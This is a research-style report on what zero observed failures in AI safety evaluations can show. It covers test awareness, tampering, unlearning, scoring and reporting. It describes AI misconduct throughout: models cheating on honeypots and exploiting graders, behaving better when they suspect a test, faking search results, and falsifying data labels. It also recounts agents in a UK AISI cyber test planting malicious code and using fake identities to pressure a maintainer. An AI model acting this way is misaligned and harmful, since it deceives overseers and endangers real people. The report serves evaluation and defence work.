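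Steering may also affect harmful behaviour directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a direction that tracks awareness may overlap with the one that controls refusal. Suppressing it could then make a model comply more often, even if believing it was being tested had no influence on its behaviour. The 8% for Sonnet 4.5 is therefore good evidence that the model could produce the behaviour, but weaker evidence that awareness had been preventing it. Evaluators could check this by measuring whether the same steering weakens refusals of requests that look nothing like a test.

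Strong steering can also damage a model's output. Heidari and colleagues excluded the empty replies that Qwen3-32B returned at some settings in their experiments. An evaluator who kept such replies and scored them as safe would create a new false zero.

Hobbhahn warns that training meant to permanently remove a model's awareness of being tested might only stop the model from mentioning it. That would leave evaluators worse off, because stated suspicion is the easiest sign of awareness to find.

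### Telling the model what the situation is

Written instructions can sometimes reduce signs of evaluation awareness more than steering does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to print a marker that reveals awareness it would otherwise leave unstated. Telling the model in its instructions that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero on every dataset. Steering was less effective. Telling the model that it was in deployment was also less effective, perhaps because developers can evaluate deployed models too. These results are for the marker, not the rate of harmful behaviour.

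peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did the reverse and measured behaviour. The test was a honeypot, a task with a tempting and easily detected way to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with cheating at 57% without it and 53% with it.

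Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated in most of the other honeypots, and peralice at first thought that Anthropic might have solved the problem. But when peralice gave the model an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, it cheated. Overall, it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the conclusions very tentative, but the results suggest that near-zero cheating rates on obvious honeypots may not carry over to less obvious opportunities to cheat.

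A model's behavior may depend more on what it infers the test is measuring than on whether it detects a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The models were working through long tasks and had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of the pattern that would produce a false zero. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the correct objective or a wrong one moved their success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

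The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A model that treats finishing the job as what the test rewards may proceed despite a warning that would stop it in real use. This matters less for the privacy category, because a request for a stranger's address makes the purpose of the test easy to guess. Awareness of being tested in this category is more likely to reduce recorded failures than to increase them.

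An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI supports the idea that a model's beliefs about the grader can drive its behaviour. They trained two copies of o3, an OpenAI model, on invented documents about what the grader and the company's leaders valued, and the two copies received opposite accounts. They used documents because stating this in the prompt might have revealed the test. TMTPost's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026) reports that the copy trained to believe the grader rewarded finished work broke a promise in 87% of cases, compared with 9% for the copy trained to believe it rewarded honesty. The figures come from a late training checkpoint of o3, so they may not apply to the released model.

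A model may also misbehave because it infers that researchers want it to. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that strengthening activations linked to sycophancy in GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, raised its evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening those linked to scheming. Whether a sycophantic model fails many times in a test or not at all may depend on what it infers the testers hope to find.

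### Tests built from real use

Evaluators can remove the signs that give a test away instead of interfering with the model. Williams and colleagues do this with replays, in which a new model continues real conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of its replays as tests, almost the same as its rate for real conversations. Many of the real conversations mislabelled as tests involved people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

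A test can underestimate failures even when the model can't tell it is being tested. The 21-fold error in the GPT-5.4 forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. Awareness of being tested probably had little to do with this error, which came mostly from the mismatch between the simulated and real settings.

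Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools, because the original files and services may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools instead. At first, a judge shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When they gave the simulator the original conversation, the matching code and records of past tool calls, the share rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

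Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) makes the case for using WildChat. Across three GPT-5 models, forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for forecasts from recent private data. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so it contains few examples of how people use newer tools.

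For a privacy category, an evaluator could select real conversations in which users asked about private individuals. This would give the model many opportunities to cause the harm while keeping the users' own wording. The selection could introduce a new pattern, so the evaluator would still have to check how often the model called these conversations tests.

Other designers write new scenarios and revise them until they look real. Ivanov reports making scheming tests that models could not distinguish from real use. OpenAI built tests from real failures that had led it to pause internal use of a long-running model. Improving the model on those tests made it behave more safely in real use, which is evidence that the tests measured something relevant. But this method needs a known failure, so it is least useful in a category where nobody has seen one.

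### An attack during a test

A case at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) shows how hard it can be to separate better behaviour from better recognition of tests. In late July 2026, UK AISI discovered that models in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters.

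UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models and found unsanctioned action in ten runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no real-world harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

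UK AISI later replayed the scenario with several Claude models, as described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Newer models attacked less often and said more often that they were in a test. Anthropic may have made them less willing to attack, or they may have been just as willing but held back because they recognised the replay. Both explanations predict these results, because more capable models tend to notice tests whether or not that affects their behaviour.

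If attacks were just as rare in the runs where a newer model's output showed no suspicion of a test, the case for better behaviour would be somewhat stronger, although the model could have detected the test without any sign of it in the output. A more direct experiment would rerun the scenario while suppressing the newer model's awareness of being tested, with random changes as a control.

Awareness of being tested might also have made the original attacks more likely. In a hacking test, the model's task is to break into things, and a model that believes everything around it is simulated has less reason to hold back. UK AISI's replays are evidence against this explanation for Mythos 5. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, and when the researchers asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. But it may not have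 believed what they told it about the target.

In its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" rather than excusing the attack as a side effect of testing. That judgement is about what Mythos 5 did and doesn't establish why newer models attacked less.

In four other incidents, a belief that the setting was unreal more plausibly influenced Claude's behaviour. Anthropic explains that an outside company told Claude during tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts such accidental access with the deliberate access in UK AISI's test. An evaluator who assumed that awareness of being tested always improves behaviour could conclude that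 these hacking tests understate harmful behaviour when they may overstate it.

### Awareness, sandbagging and ordinary good behaviour

UK AISI also tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously attempted to. All the models it tested could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so UK AISI says it can't rule out that this affected their behaviour. But a model that can recognise every scenario might also never sabotage research in real use, in which case the finding of zero attempts would be accurate.

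Direct interventions suggest that awareness of being tested sometimes changes a model's behaviour little. Fable 5.1 cheated almost as often after peralice announced the benchmark, and the six models that Hsu and Arnesen tested did not respond significantly to a similar announcement. The results for Fable 5.2 show that neither finding can be extended to every model or harm, but the findings do mean that evaluators shouldn't discard by default every trial in which a model recognised the test. Reporting the bound with and without those trials would let readers see how much it depends on including them.

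When a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, its motive may be innocent. Anthropic's researchers concluded that Sonnet 4.5's better conduct in tests was not malicious, and Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* compares this to people behaving better when they think someone is watching. A user whose address the model gives away is harmed whatever the motive, but the motive matters for predicting what else the model might do, since a model that deliberately hides its intentions could also adapt to the next test.

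Sandbagging is a narrower explanation. In the privacy category, it would mean deliberately supplying a false address when the model could find the real one. Awareness of being tested may help a model decide when to sandbag, but a model can recognise a test and still do its best. Refusing openly isn't sandbagging, because the model isn't pretending to be incapable.

To show that an ordinary model is sandbagging, an evaluator needs evidence that it can do better and that it is failing deliberately. Showing that it can do better is harder than with a model set up to sandbag, because an ordinary model has no known password that restores its performance. If its score rises after the evaluator suppresses its awareness of being tested or gives it a worked example, the first test underestimated its ability, but the low score could still have come from poor elicitation. A written plan to answer badly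 would be much stronger evidence of intent, although a model could plan without writing anything down.

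## What would show that a model is robust or incapable?

Suppose a model has no privacy failures, and neither a faulty test nor sandbagging explains it. The model may be robust, meaning that it can reveal a stranger's address but reliably declines, or it may be incapable of revealing one. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe inability as lacking a capability "even absent any safeguards". Robustness can come from safeguards around the model, which they call control, or from the model's own consistent behaviour, which they call trustworthiness.

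Evaluators can support a claim that a model is robust only by attacking it in the form that people will use. If they want to claim that it is incapable, they have to remove its safeguards and then do their best to help it succeed.

The difference between a robust model and an incapable one matters most when a developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the safeguards in place, but anyone who downloads the weights can alter them to remove those safeguards. A released model is therefore safe in a harm category only if it lacks the relevant ability and would be hard to teach.

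### When the refusals are gone

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had hardened. They tampered with each model using nine kinds of attack, such as further training on harmful examples, and tried 40 settings of each. They counted only altered models that had lost no more than 10% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. An automatic scorer rated replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. For every model, at least one attack raised the average score above 0.74. A result of zero failures that depends on refusals is therefore very weak evidence about a model whose weights are public.

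When safeguards fail, models also tend to produce harmful content in categories where tests had found none. In *HarmProfile* (August 2026), Ma, Wu and colleagues collected over 80,000 harmful texts from 23 leading models in a setting where the models' safeguards often failed. Every model produced harmful content in all 15 categories, including privacy, self-harm and weapons. If no model fails in one of these categories on an ordinary benchmark, it is therefore unlikely that the models are completely unable to produce such content.

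How much this shows depends on the harm. A hateful text is harmful as it stands, but a text that "exposes" somebody may contain invented details. In one of the researchers' examples, the model Kimi made up realistic personal information for a harassing message. The privacy results therefore show that the models would write such texts, but don't show that they could find a real address.

Ma and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more harmful and more varied content, but only the trend in variety was statistically significant (r = 0.55, p = 0.018, compared with r = 0.35, p = 0.149 for harmfulness).

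The researchers also found a gap much like a false zero, in which thousands of samples missed topics that the model could write about when asked. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote more than 5,000 hateful texts, but new topics became rare after about 3,000. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 suggest 100 topics that had not come up, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote about all of them.

### Retraining as a test of inability

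Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the knowledge was gone. They used eight unlearning methods to make 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, then attacked each version with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering. They scored the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that could have dangerous uses, where guessing scores 25%. The table shows scores for the original model and the best version from three of the methods.

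| Version of the model | Score before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that, after representation rerouting, the model knew little more than a random guesser. But further training restored nearly all of the lost score. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step recovered over 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. That is far too little training to teach a model so much biology, so the knowledge had almost certainly survived. TAR resisted better, but it also damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

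Tampering is useful even for a model whose weights will stay private. In tests by Che and colleagues, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. Fine-tuning did at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. If fine-tuning can't bring out an ability, prompts probably can't either. Because there were exceptions, fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can bring out rather than a guaranteed upper bound, and the 65 versions all came from one model.

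### Abilities that the model never learned

The alternative to unlearning is to keep the knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter removed the 8% to 9% of documents that contained several terms linked to dangerous biology. The filtered models scored much lower than an unfiltered one on questions about the subject, with no apparent loss elsewhere.

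The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using 305 million tokens of scientific text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models treated with unlearning or similar methods.

Retraining on unrelated text gave an even clearer contrast, quickly undoing one of the post-training methods but having no effect on the filtered models. Such retraining is a good check on any claim that a model is incapable. If a model regains knowledge of dangerous biology after training on general encyclopedia articles, it must have had that knowledge all along, because the articles can't have taught it.

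When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it as well as the unfiltered one did. Adding a second defence fixed this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. A model that lacks the knowledge itself may therefore be capable once somebody connects a search tool. The questions were also only a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and some were easy to guess. Choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the full set, so the researchers used versions designed to make guessing harder.

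O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much, because an attacker who can run 100 can cheaply run thousands more. They expect data to be the bigger obstacle. The questions and documents they used cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker who already had suitable data could undo the filtering for less than $100 of computing time.

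Their own experiments used models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data and later trained the models on those proteins. Filtering did more damage to larger models, and the damage cost more to repair. But repairing even a 3-billion-parameter model cost only about $47 to $79 in computing time.

Other researchers have made filtering harder to undo, using medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word parts instead of whole documents. For their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered documents and also regularly trained the model to get worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker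 needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to make the model match an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much, but 2 million tokens is still a small amount of text.

None of these results supports the unqualified claim that a model "cannot" do something. A defensible claim must include the amount of retraining, such as "it still failed after 300 million tokens of relevant papers", and concern a harm that requires precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works poorly against tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. It is hardly realistic to claim that a fluent model is unable to produce harassment or hate speech.

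### Incompetence that scores as safety

Some harms need skill as well as knowledge, and a model that lacks the skill can get a good safety score by failing at them. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit by Wang, Han and colleagues (July 2026), ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. One test, AgentHarm, gives an agent harmful tasks and grades how much of each it completes, so refusing a task and failing at it both count as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of the 18 models that completed the three main tests, at 0.89, although it got only 30% on a difficult science test where guessing would score 25%.

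InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Llama 3.1 8B gave a usable output in 116 of 300 cases. Its safety rate was 74% if unusable outputs count as safe and 12% if they count as successful attacks. Models with more general knowledge tended to give a larger share of usable outputs (correlation +0.55), so counting unusable outputs as safe tends to favour the weakest models.

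The scoring formula can also determine whether a safety test measures general ability. In R-Judge, models read records of an agent's actions and judge whether the actions were unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at +0.71 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The share of safe records correctly recognised correlated at only +0.16 with MMLU scores.

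But incompetence doesn't fully explain AgentHarm scores. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.72 between these scores and resistance to jailbreaks in a separate test. This suggests AgentHarm measures willingness to a considerable extent. The estimate comes from 19 models and has a wide interval (0.17 to 0.97), and the adjustment used tests of knowledge, not of planning or tool use.

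An evaluator can tell the explanations apart by recording refusals separately from failed attempts, and by running harmless tasks that need the same skill. For the privacy category, the evaluator could ask the model to find a public library's address with its search tool. The table shows the likely results of a few such checks.

| Check | The model can find the address but declines | The model can't find it |
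|---|---|---|
| Look up a public library's address | It succeeds | It fails |
| Remove the model's refusals | It gives the real address | It complies but gives a wrong address |
| Train it on a few worked examples | It soon succeeds | It hardly improves |
| Train it briefly on unrelated text | It may start to give real addresses | Nothing changes |

A test can also overstate risk if it counts a model as dangerous for complying with harmful requests that it lacks the ability to carry out. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose under attack, some attacks produced models that complied with harmful requests but might have been too damaged to give useful help.

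### A laboratory trial with no significant difference

For many harms, the risk depends on whether a person can do more with the model than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

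The main outcome was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that is harmless to people. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is a null result in the sense that the difference was not statistically significant, though some people in both groups succeeded.

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, and the lower observed rates left the trial with little power. If models had doubled the odds of success, to a rate of about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect, or 73% if they had tripled the odds.

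Other outcomes suggest a modest benefit. Among participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose that analysis after the trial, partly because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

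The trial is much more informative than zero failures on a benchmark because it had a comparison group and a known base rate, which let readers calculate how large an effect it could have missed. It is good evidence that those models didn't give novices a very large benefit over eight weeks. It doesn't show that the models lacked the ability, because participants had only four hours of training in how to use them, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for advice. The models also had weaknesses, such as often giving wrong DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and leading models have improved greatly since 2025.

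### The weak premise in inability arguments

Developers can present a claim of inability in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. To argue that their systems could not cause a catastrophe, developers were relying mainly on inability in 2024, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the standard form of the argument. A red team identifies ways to cause the harm and designs tasks that a model would have to be able to do before it could cause the harm in those ways. The model fails those tasks even after fine-tuning. The developer must also argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out such abilities, that the model won't acquire them while in use, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause the harm.

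The weakest premise is that elicitation is reliable. Goemans and colleagues, who apply the argument to cyberattacks, say elicitation can be insufficient because evaluators don't try hard enough or because the model sandbags. They recommend fine-tuning as evidence against both, but say it could fail if, for example, a hostile state has better training examples than the evaluator or the examples teach a method that doesn't suit the model. Their claim that these are the only two causes is, in their words, "left as an assumption unsupported by evidence".

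They suggest setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that a modest improvement in elicitation would not make the model dangerous. The results from Che and colleagues show how large the margin might need to be. With representation rerouting, the best prompts got the model to 28%, and fine-tuning got it to 66%. A developer who had tested only with prompts and allowed a margin of 20 points would still have underestimated the fine-tuned result by 18 points.

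A mathematical proof of inability would avoid the problem, but modern models are too opaque for one. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), this is why developers have to rely on observed behaviour. Arguments that a model is incapable will also stop working as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will eventually have to argue that a capable model won't cause unacceptable harm. Developers of the leading models probably already have to do this for cyberattacks, given the attacks on real targets during UK AISI's tests in July 2026.

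### Evidence that a capable model is robust

Showing that a model is robust requires several kinds of evidence, because each rules out a different explanation for zero observed failures. If the test detects a positive control and the model also shows no failures on new and reworded questions, the test is probably not faulty, but a different or more persistent attacker might still succeed.

Using several attack methods helps only if they exploit different weaknesses. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well their 11 attacks worked, and that similar techniques tended to succeed and fail on the same models. An evaluator who tries ten variants of role play may therefore learn little more than one variant would show, and would do better to combine role play with an automated search, human experts and fine-tuning. In the study, the combinations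 that best predicted a model's worst result usually mixed different families of attack.

Failures also have to stay rare as effort increases, because even a tiny chance of success per attempt adds up over many attempts. Evaluators can test this by increasing the number of attempts, for example from 100 to 1,000 and then 10,000, and reporting the number of failures at each stage. If failures rise in proportion to attempts, the model has a small but steady weakness that a persistent attacker will exploit. If there are still none at 10,000, an attacker would probably need a better method as well as more time.

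Claude Fable 5 shows how specific a claim of robustness has to be. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, using a search that broke two other models. That is good evidence that the model, together with Anthropic's filters, is robust against one kind of attack on a few heavily defended subjects. The evidence doesn't extend to privacy, where Franco's tree search got six failures, or to a stolen copy of the weights running without the filters.

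## How should a category with no failures be reported and used?

Most readers see the results of a safety test only as a table or a single score. In the invented benchmark, the privacy category would appear in the table as a row of eight zeros, and its effect on the overall score would depend on how the designers combine the categories.

### What a row of zeros does to an average

Suppose two of the eight models have these failure rates, with 50 prompts in each category:

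| Category | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm promotion | 10% | 58% |
| Each of eight other categories | 10% | 4% |
| Privacy violation | 0% | 0% |
| Average without privacy | 10% | 10% |
| Average with privacy | 9% | 9% |

Adding a category of zeros to nine others multiplies every model's average by nine tenths. The models stay in the same order, but this can change a decision that depends on a threshold. If a company rejects any model with an average failure rate above 9.5%, both models pass only because of the privacy category.

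The effect can be larger if the score pools all the prompts. Each model failed on 45 of the 450 other prompts. If the benchmark had 500 privacy prompts instead of 50, the pooled failure rate would drop from 9% (45 of 500) to 4.7% (45 of 950). Test designers could therefore nearly halve every model's failure rate by adding prompts that no model fails.

A missing result can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a third model failed on 43 of the same 450 prompts, but nobody ran the privacy test on it. Its average failure rate over nine categories is 9.6%, so it ranks below Model A, which has a rate of 9%, even though it failed on fewer of the prompts they share.

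The average also hides Model B's failures on more than half of the self-harm prompts. Publishing each model's worst category beside its average would reveal them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports real results that an average could hide. In multi-turn conversations, the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on tracking and surveillance. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue against a single safety score for a related reason in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. They want developers to report a model's abilities, its behaviour under attack and its developer's openness separately.

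### Why questions that every model passes can't rank models

Item response theory, a family of statistical models used to design exams, makes it possible to calculate how much each question contributes to a ranking. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied it to six safety benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each. They gave each model a safety ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones. The probability of a safe reply is:

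P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The information that the question provides about the model's ability is:

a² × P × (1 − P)

For a given discrimination, a prompt provides the most information when the model has an even chance of failing it, where P × (1 − P) is 0.25. When the model passes 99% of the time, P × (1 − P) is about 0.01. Fifty such prompts therefore provide about as much information as two that the model passes half the time.

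Before choosing the most informative questions, Spagliardi and colleagues discarded any whose results had a variance of 0.01 or less across models. With 77 models, a single failure gives a variance of 0.013, so this rule removes only questions on which every model got the same verdict, which would include all 50 privacy prompts.

A few failures in a category can be enough to tell models apart. On a set of 1,000 prompts from Anthropic's red teaming, 67 of 77 models gave safe replies more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The method separates such models by how many prompts they failed on and how difficult those prompts were, so it can't separate models whose replies were all safe.

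A question that doesn't help rank models can still be worth asking. Spagliardi and colleagues ranked models on AIR-Bench 2024 using six prompts per model, each chosen based on the model's earlier replies. This ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all 5,694 prompts. But AIR-Bench covers 314 narrow risk categories, so six prompts left at least 308 of them untested for each model. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that their estimates for each question apply only to the models they tested. A privacy prompt that no current model fails could still distinguish between later models.

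### Drop it, keep it, rewrite it or mark it

Dropping the category from the ranking stops the zeros from lowering every average, without changing the models' order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leaves out two older tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them. Evaluators should still publish the zero outside the ranking so that readers know whether the models passed the test or never took it.

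Keeping the questions lets evaluators notice if a later model gets worse. OpenAI does this with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. The case for keeping them is strong because Claude Fable 5.1 failed under persuasion in three categories where Fable 5 had not. Fifty privacy prompts would probably reveal a rise in the failure rate to 5%, but miss a rise to 1% more often than not.

Harder questions may reveal differences between the models again. When its standard tests became too easy, OpenAI built new ones from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. Scores on the new tests can't be compared with scores on the old ones, and OpenAI warns that they don't represent failure rates in ordinary use. Choosing questions that particular models failed also makes those models look worse than others. A category with no known failures has no failed conversations to build from,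 so designers would have to try new wordings, languages or tools.

Marking the category as "not established" is right when the test also found no failures in a positive control, or when nobody ran one. The table would then show a dash and a reason instead of 0%. Using the label for every zero would be too cautious, because a result backed by thousands of varied attacks would be reported the same way as one from 50 weak questions.

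For the invented benchmark, it is best to leave privacy out of the average, keep the 50 prompts for testing later models, and write harder ones. Whether to report the current result as 0% or a dash depends on the positive control.

### When two zeros can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and they must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

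Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The new method succeeded on 89% of requests and the older one on 31%. But the new method's developers scored the most promising of 392 replies to each request for their own method, and only a single reply for the older one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. A fairer test would have scored 392 of the 500 wordings that the older method produced for each request.

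Two zeros can differ in strength as evidence when the models were sampled different numbers of times. Suppose an evaluator sends each of the 50 privacy prompts once to one model and 392 times to another, and counts a prompt as a failure if any reply is harmful. Both models score 0 in 50. A model with a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply each time would pass the single-reply test about 61% of the time but would almost certainly fail the repeated test, so the second zero is much stronger evidence of a low failure rate.

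If the evaluator kept every reply, they can still compare the two models on the first reply to each prompt. Both then have 0 failures in 50 replies, so the test shows no difference between them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that such corrections are often impossible because researchers didn't keep detailed enough records.

As Franco's results showed, a zero under one attack method also doesn't imply a zero under another, even if the other is weaker overall.

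How valid the measurement is depends largely on the judge, which may be worse at recognising one model's harmful replies than another's. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's failures and 45% of the second's, observing 0 failures in 50 for each gives an upper bound on the true failure rate of 6.5% for the first model and 12.9% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each tested model and each attack method.

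### What to publish with a zero

Kaur proposes that evaluators complete a 22-field template for each model and harm category. Several fields describe the harm, the assumed attacker, the elicitation procedure and what counts as one trial. Others give the exact number of trials and failures, the number of replies per prompt and how strongly the replies are correlated.

The template also requires the exact upper bound, calculated from the actual counts, and a second bound from a method that allows for correlated results. Evaluators then report how often the procedure finds the harm in a positive control and in an acceptable model, and how results change with rewording and unfamiliar attacks.

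Another field is for the strongest claim the test supports. A test of any size with no failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate, but stronger claims require more prompts. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests, and runs AdvBench's 520 prompts without a failure. Kaur thinks the developer should report only the upper bound of one in 174, instead of writing that it observed no harmful outputs. If the harm may be too rare for any practical test to detect, the developer would say so in the last field and name the other evidence it relies on.

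Developers have rarely published even the basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dating from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate, presumably the Claude 2 figure of four prompts in 328. None of the nine gave the correlations needed to interpret such a result. In the wider field, Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

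OpenAI was more careful in its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra. In one test, models worked on very hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a planted service outside the task. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI states that this result doesn't prove Astra would respect every boundary in real use, and that the test covered only two planted services. Six days after publishing the report, OpenAI expanded its discussion of what an absence of failures can show.

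Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI gives percentages without the number of tasks. In simulated office work, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases without a policy requiring it to ask before risky actions, and in 0.3% with the policy. The difference is probably due to chance, but readers need the counts to check. In the same table, none of the four models took a destructive action with the policy in place, while three of them did so in 2.4% to 2.9% of cases without it. The tasks can therefore elicit the harm, and the policy probably accounts for most of the zeros.

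Where OpenAI gives exact counts, readers can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor never flagged Astra for behaviour that was part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the upper bound is about one in 18,000. OpenAI has used artificial examples to check that the monitor can raise this flag.

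A large number of runs can still provide weak evidence. In a test by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm this would do. The second result gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 6,700. But Astra often said that it suspected a test, and Apollo had only three days for testing, so Apollo doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence either way.

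In its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic words a null result differently: "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." This describes the outcome of a search without suggesting that no such jailbreak exists, but how much the result means still depends on how much effort went into the search.

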